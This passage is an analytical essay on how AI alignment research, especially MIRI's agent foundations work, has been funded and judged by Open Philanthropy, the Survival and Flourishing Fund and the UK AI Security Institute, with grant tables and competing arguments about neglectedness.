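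John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the way the field selects its researchers eventually leaves most of them working on easy problems, whether or not those are the right ones. He gives the example of two newcomers who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, realises how hard this is, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge their answers. He soon has some small results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can see that he has results, although nobody can easily measure whether the results make a catastrophe less likely.

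Wentworth adds a second mechanism, "flinching away". In his example, a researcher called Carol notices that someone could tamper with the sensors used to check on an AI system, and briefly considers how to manage without trustworthy sensors. She sees no way to begin, so she turns back to something easier and justifies it afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier version is useful progress or that future AI systems will solve the hard part. Wentworth also argues that companies add to this drift toward easier problems, because a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly will prefer safety researchers whose views can be made to fit that plan.

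If Wentworth is right, good approaches to hard problems would stay neglected nearly as often as bad ones, so a donor could learn very little from neglect. But he concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, since his selection model works the same either way. The model explains how valuable work might lack funding, but it doesn't show that any particular unfunded work is valuable. He also wants to recruit people who can make progress on the hard problems, roughly at the level of a physicist with a doctorate, and doesn't suggest paying people like Alice to continue. He thinks the recruits should form a community mostly separate from the present field. Money would relieve a shortage of such people only slowly.

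Readers disagreed about the essay. In a later review of the year's posts, one reader gave it minus four points and thought that much of what Wentworth criticised was correct prioritisation of problems that people can solve. The same reader pointed out that the field, including many agent foundations approaches, was growing every year, and disliked the essay's guesses about opponents' psychology. Another gave it plus four and found its description of flinching insightful, but thought that people with good taste can do excellent alignment research by following their curiosity, without confronting the central problem directly.

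Someone who had given up agent foundations objected that experiments involve much more drudgery than theory, and said this was partly why they had stayed with theory for too long. A researcher can avoid unpleasant work by proving theorems just as well as by running easy experiments. Wentworth's story about flinching therefore doesn't favour either kind of research unless one already knows which problems matter.

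Most AI researchers had never looked at agent foundations, so their neglect of it gives a donor little evidence about its value. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers had looked at it, and their doubts are stronger evidence.

### What an extra dollar would change

Even a promising approach is a poor use of money if someone else would have paid for it, a concern effective altruists call replaceability. Dewey thought AI researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect HRAD than other alignment research, so if HRAD turned out to matter, a funder would have supported important work that nobody else was going to fund. MIRI could also expand with just more money, whereas other technical safety grants took a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time.

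Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from training more people who understood both machine learning and the risks from advanced AI. He thought highly reliable agent design (HRAD) was much less useful for this because so few AI researchers were interested in it. He was "excited to support at least some HRAD work", but was more enthusiastic about nearly everything else in the programme.

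He wanted enough HRAD research to keep producing evidence about whether it would apply to advanced AI, to give other researchers a chance to come across it and become advocates, and to make it likely that people would find out if it was more important than it seemed. This was an unusual way to decide how much research to support, because it didn't depend on the value of the next dollar. In 2017 he thought MIRI was already about the right size for these purposes, and he was ambivalent about using the funder's money to expand its HRAD work.

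When nobody can estimate the chance of success, this argument is better than the formula. A small team can discover whether an approach produces useful results, and doubling its size doesn't double what people learn. But the argument only works if the team does research that could reveal failure, such as the AlphaGo study that Dewey had proposed. The grants that followed were for general support, so MIRI was free to do other work.

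Cotton-Barratt reached a similar conclusion in 2016 by comparing groups' need for money with their need for staff. Two or three years earlier, he had thought that AI safety most needed to become a normal academic field, and that MIRI's research was poorly suited to that. By 2016 others were working on it. Open Philanthropy had given more than $5 million to set up CHAI at Berkeley, and DeepMind and OpenAI were hiring safety researchers. These groups were short of suitable people, and extra donations wouldn't produce them quickly. MIRI had candidates to hire but had just missed its fundraising target.

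He guessed, with great uncertainty, that this made MIRI between 5 and 20 times more attractive to someone giving money than to someone deciding where to work. That range is wide enough to change where a donor should give. If a donor thinks a year of machine-learning safety research is worth ten times as much as a year of MIRI's research, a dollar to MIRI does twice as much good as a dollar to the machine-learning group at a factor of 20, but half as much at a factor of 5.

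Cotton-Barratt also wasn't convinced by any research agenda, including MIRI's, and thought the field should pursue a portfolio of them. MIRI's share of the total was shrinking as other groups grew, so he saw more value in adding to it. How much a second approach adds depends on when it would succeed. If the main approach has a 50% chance and the neglected one has a 10% chance, then:

- if the neglected approach can succeed only where the main one does too, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 50%;
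- if the two are independent, it rises to 55%;
- if the neglected approach can succeed only where the main one fails, it rises to 60%.

A portfolio argument is strongest for research that would still work if training AI systems on human judgements did not. MIRI's supporters believed this about agent foundations, and Dewey partly agreed, saying that serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about HRAD. However, the theory also has to be ready before advanced AI is built, so if the main approach fails and AI develops quickly, neither approach helps.

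Cotton-Barratt also argued that as AI systems improved, companies would pay for solutions to immediate safety problems, so donors could do more good by funding research aimed at AI that was further away. He thought this applied to money more than to people's careers, because a researcher can do short-term work while keeping its long-term uses in mind. His prediction about companies has held up, since they now employ most of the people who adjust and test their models. But the argument is a less persuasive reason to give than it was in 2016, because advanced AI now seems closer. MIRI's leaders parted with their agent foundations team in 2024 mainly because they doubted that results would come in time.

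A grant also takes up the time of people who might have done something better. Cotton-Barratt worried about this but thought MIRI's researchers often lacked the background for machine-learning work. Open Philanthropy likewise believed supporting MIRI would generally not draw safety researchers away from the top AI laboratories, where it guessed they would do more good. This was reasonable in 2016. A mathematician who wants to work on alignment now has more choices, so more is lost if agent foundations is the wrong one.

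Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, thought that no AI safety research had yet won general acceptance. In the same discussion, she argued that researchers with secure funding should choose between approaches themselves, since they know more about their own problem than a funder does. She accepted that secure funding might make the typical researcher less productive, but expected it to improve the rare successes, which she thought accounted for most of the value. Nobody can check whether this tradeoff is worthwhile until the successes appear, and by then a funder may have paid for many unproductive years.

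### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy made four grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, worth about $14.6 million altogether.

| Year | Amount | Period | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year, with renewal likely | Doubts about its own assessment, variety of approaches, MIRI's past contributions |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | One very positive review, less worry about signalling |
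| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | A committee's aggregated judgements |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | A committee's aggregated judgements |

In 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and had a little over a year's spending in reserve. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending more time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and other staff. He would put anything beyond it into prizes for solving open problems. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because it had a low opinion of the research.

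Open Philanthropy justified its grant to MIRI partly on the grounds that the work was neglected. Few people were qualified to judge the research, so Open Philanthropy's own assessment might be wrong, and if the research was better than it looked, traditional funders were unlikely to step in. MIRI also differed from others in expecting catastrophic accidents to be likely and general safety measures to be hard to build, and Open Philanthropy wanted somebody to concentrate on how the standard approaches could fail.

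Open Philanthropy's other reasons for the grant would have applied in a crowded field too. MIRI had described the value alignment problem early and had helped start other organisations, including the Center for Applied Rationality. Its senior staff had also spent a great deal of time on the review. Open Philanthropy thought they deserved a "participation grant" for this, and expected to ask for more of their time. Because the $500,000 covered all these reasons together, nobody can tell how much of it was given because MIRI's approach was neglected.

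Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount partly because it would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". The amount was about what Open Philanthropy expected to give good, though not the very best, academics in the field.

The largest funder in a small field has reason to worry about what its grants signal, because other donors copy it. But it is hard to use a grant both to send a message and to buy research. If a dollar to MIRI did several times as much good as a dollar elsewhere, a funder that gave less for fear of seeming too enthusiastic would give up most of the benefit. Open Philanthropy also published its reservations, which was a way to prevent a misunderstanding without reducing the grant. Cotton-Barratt thought that withholding money to make MIRI change direction was uncooperative,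 and that he should donate and tell its staff his concerns.

In its 2016 write-up, Open Philanthropy said that to justify further funding after two years, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case that the research was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's machine-learning agenda, or some new benefit of another kind. In 2017, before the two years had passed, an admired machine-learning researcher praised logical induction, and Open Philanthropy increased the grant to $3.75 million over three years. That is $1.25 million a year, close to the $1.5 million it had refused the year before.

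Open Philanthropy said it would not generally give any laboratory so much based on one review, but this review strengthened a case that already included MIRI's distinctive views and its history in the field. The claim that MIRI's work had a chance of being extremely valuable took into account "how different it is from other research on AI safety", so the portfolio argument was still part of the reasoning. Open Philanthropy had also made several more grants in AI safety by then, and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. This shows how much that concern had mattered in 2016, since it could ease without any change in MIRI's research.

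The funder now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's yearly budget but fell short because MIRI grew. MIRI spent $3.75 million in 2018, and an even yearly share of the grant would have paid for only a third of that.

A committee for effective altruism support set the size of Open Philanthropy's next two grants, in 2019 and 2020, by combining its members' judgements. In write-ups a few sentences long, Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, but did not explain why they now justified several million dollars more. Combining judgements is a sensible way to choose a number when the case rests on hunches, but it gives outsiders no reasoning to examine. The largest grant had one of the shortest explanations, and was made while MIRI was keeping most of its new research secret.

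According to MIRI, the 2020 grant and the second half of the 2019 grant together provided $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. MIRI received smaller grants at the same time, including $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists.

By 2020 it was harder to call MIRI neglected, because its annual spending had risen from $1.75 million in 2016 to $7.5 million. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar added to the larger budget does less than a quarter as much good, unless the research has become more than four times as promising. The rest of AI safety had grown too, so MIRI might still have looked neglected by comparison. But the argument for a cautious $500,000 grant could not justify one 15 times as large without new evidence, and Open Philanthropy published none after the review of logical induction. At the end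 of 2020, MIRI announced that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed.

### Who pays for the work now

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has since put most of its effort into research on existing kinds of AI. In 2021, its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment that work with deep learning systems* invited applications for grants of up to $1 million over two years. In 2025, it issued a broader request, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, and expected to spend about $40 million over five months.

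Agent foundations was barely eligible for Open Philanthropy's 2025 funding. *TAIS RFP* (2025) describes 21 research areas, with a star beside Open Philanthropy's favourites and a dagger beside those for which it would set a "high bar". One of the dagger areas includes research into the nature of agency and intelligence. Applicants could ask how to recognise an agent, which superintelligent minds would keep their goals after examining themselves, or whether an AI system stores its goals separately from its beliefs. They needed a strong record of progress on difficult philosophical questions, and Open Philanthropy preferred proposals that tried to connect the theory with experiments. It encouraged applicants who were also considering another area to choose the other area instead.

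Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the high bar. The subject has had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and the funder might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless ones. The first reason contradicts Wentworth's account of why the field is neglected, in which researchers drift away from hard theoretical problems because they are unpleasant to work on. Open Philanthropy thought these problems attracted more interest than their record deserved. Both can be true of different people. A beginner with a grant for a few months needs something to show for it, and a mathematician may enjoy studying agency much more than testing chatbots.

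The second reason reverses Open Philanthropy's earlier position. In 2016 it gave MIRI some money partly because the research was hard to judge and might be better than it seemed, but in 2025 it treated the same difficulty as a reason to turn most applicants away. The change is defensible, because in 2016 it was dealing with one organisation it had known for years, in a field with few other places to put its money. An open call brings in strangers, and its staff now have plenty of other proposals they can evaluate. But if every large funder reasons this way, work that is hard to judge will stay unfunded even if some of it is excellent.

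Open Philanthropy still welcomed theoretical work. One of its favourite topics for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds was estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal workings. It was also open to mathematics about why neural networks generalise as they do, provided researchers checked that their assumptions held in real networks. It offered planning grants of three to six months for entirely new ways to align superintelligence, because it was far from certain that existing research would be enough. This is Cotton-Barratt's portfolio argument, but with much stricter requirements, since these proposals also had to meet a high bar.

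Coefficient Giving still considers neglectedness when it evaluates grants. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, advertises places with the funder's grantmaking team on its page *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which lists assessing importance, neglectedness and tractability among the tasks. MATS says the team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. With that much money going to technical safety, agent foundations must be more neglected relative to the field than it was in 2016, so its low priority comes from the funder's view of its tractability.

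Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been more willing to fund it. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where twelve evaluators, called recommenders, considered applications in 2025. For every applicant, each recommender draws a curve showing how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. The curves slope downward because returns diminish, and each recommender decides how steeply. A recommender might value the first $50,000 for a two-person group very highly and anything above $200,000 hardly at all. Tallinn draws similar curves for how far he wants to defer to each recommender. A program then combines all the curves, and he can make final adjustments.

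The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recipients who work on agent foundations or natural abstractions. Part of the money was based on the recommendations of each of two groups, the Main Track and the Freedom Track, and part on an average across all the recommenders.

| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Average of all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
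| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) | $43,000 | $161,000 | $40,000 | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |

The six received about $1.7 million, or 5% of the $34.3 million that the fund recommended in the round. Both tracks supported all six, so the money didn't depend on a single group of enthusiasts. A third track, which concentrated on fairness, gave them nothing. The fund explains how it calculates the amounts but not why the recommenders drew their curves as they did, so a reader can't tell whether the recommenders who favored CORAL did so because of its results or because so few others support it.

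Some of the recommenders were close to the work. Soares and Malo Bourgon, both of MIRI, were two of the six Main Track recommenders, and MIRI receives half of the Eisenstat grant on the programme's behalf. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had vouched for MIRI in 2017, was in the Freedom Track. This is the trade-off Larks described, since people who can judge the research tend to know the researchers. Wentworth depends on funders himself, which is relevant to his complaint about their preferences but doesn't make it wrong.

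MIRI itself was to receive up to $1,607,000, nearly all from the Freedom Track. This money no longer supported agent foundations, because MIRI's agent foundations team had left the year before. Most of it, $1,392,000, was a pledge to match other people's donations. Almost all of the $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, was also a matching pledge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced these pledges to encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on it. They suit a group with many potential supporters, but could be worth very little for research that nobody else will fund. None of the money for the six recipients in the table depended on a matching pledge.

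In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute another $20–40 million and to announce its recommendations during the autumn.

The British government has tried to bring in academics who had not worked on alignment before. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. The institute "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". It sorted the research problems by academic discipline so that an economist or a learning theorist could start from familiar questions.

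This is a different kind of neglect from the one Soares described. Economics and learning theory have plenty of researchers, but UK AISI thought they were neglecting alignment. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions. Staff judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and chose 60. Neglect influenced which subjects the fund advertised, but it wasn't a criterion for choosing between proposals.

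One of the winning projects applies the economics of incentives and information to AI. The questions that Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues will study include what an AI system should remember and what it should forget, a choice that designers of human institutions never have. The project is abstract work on how agents behave, though it isn't agent foundations. The response suggests that academics will take up theoretical questions about alignment when a funder frames them in the terms of their own discipline and pays for the work. Soares may have concluded too quickly that such questions needed a separate institution, although the problems MIRI chose were further from any existing discipline.

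The fund gave each project between £50,000 and £1 million, and about £27 million in all. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the awards in February 2026 and promised a second round. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A salaried professor can wait for the next call much more easily than someone like Altair, who after three years of independent work on a theory of agency thought he might need several more.
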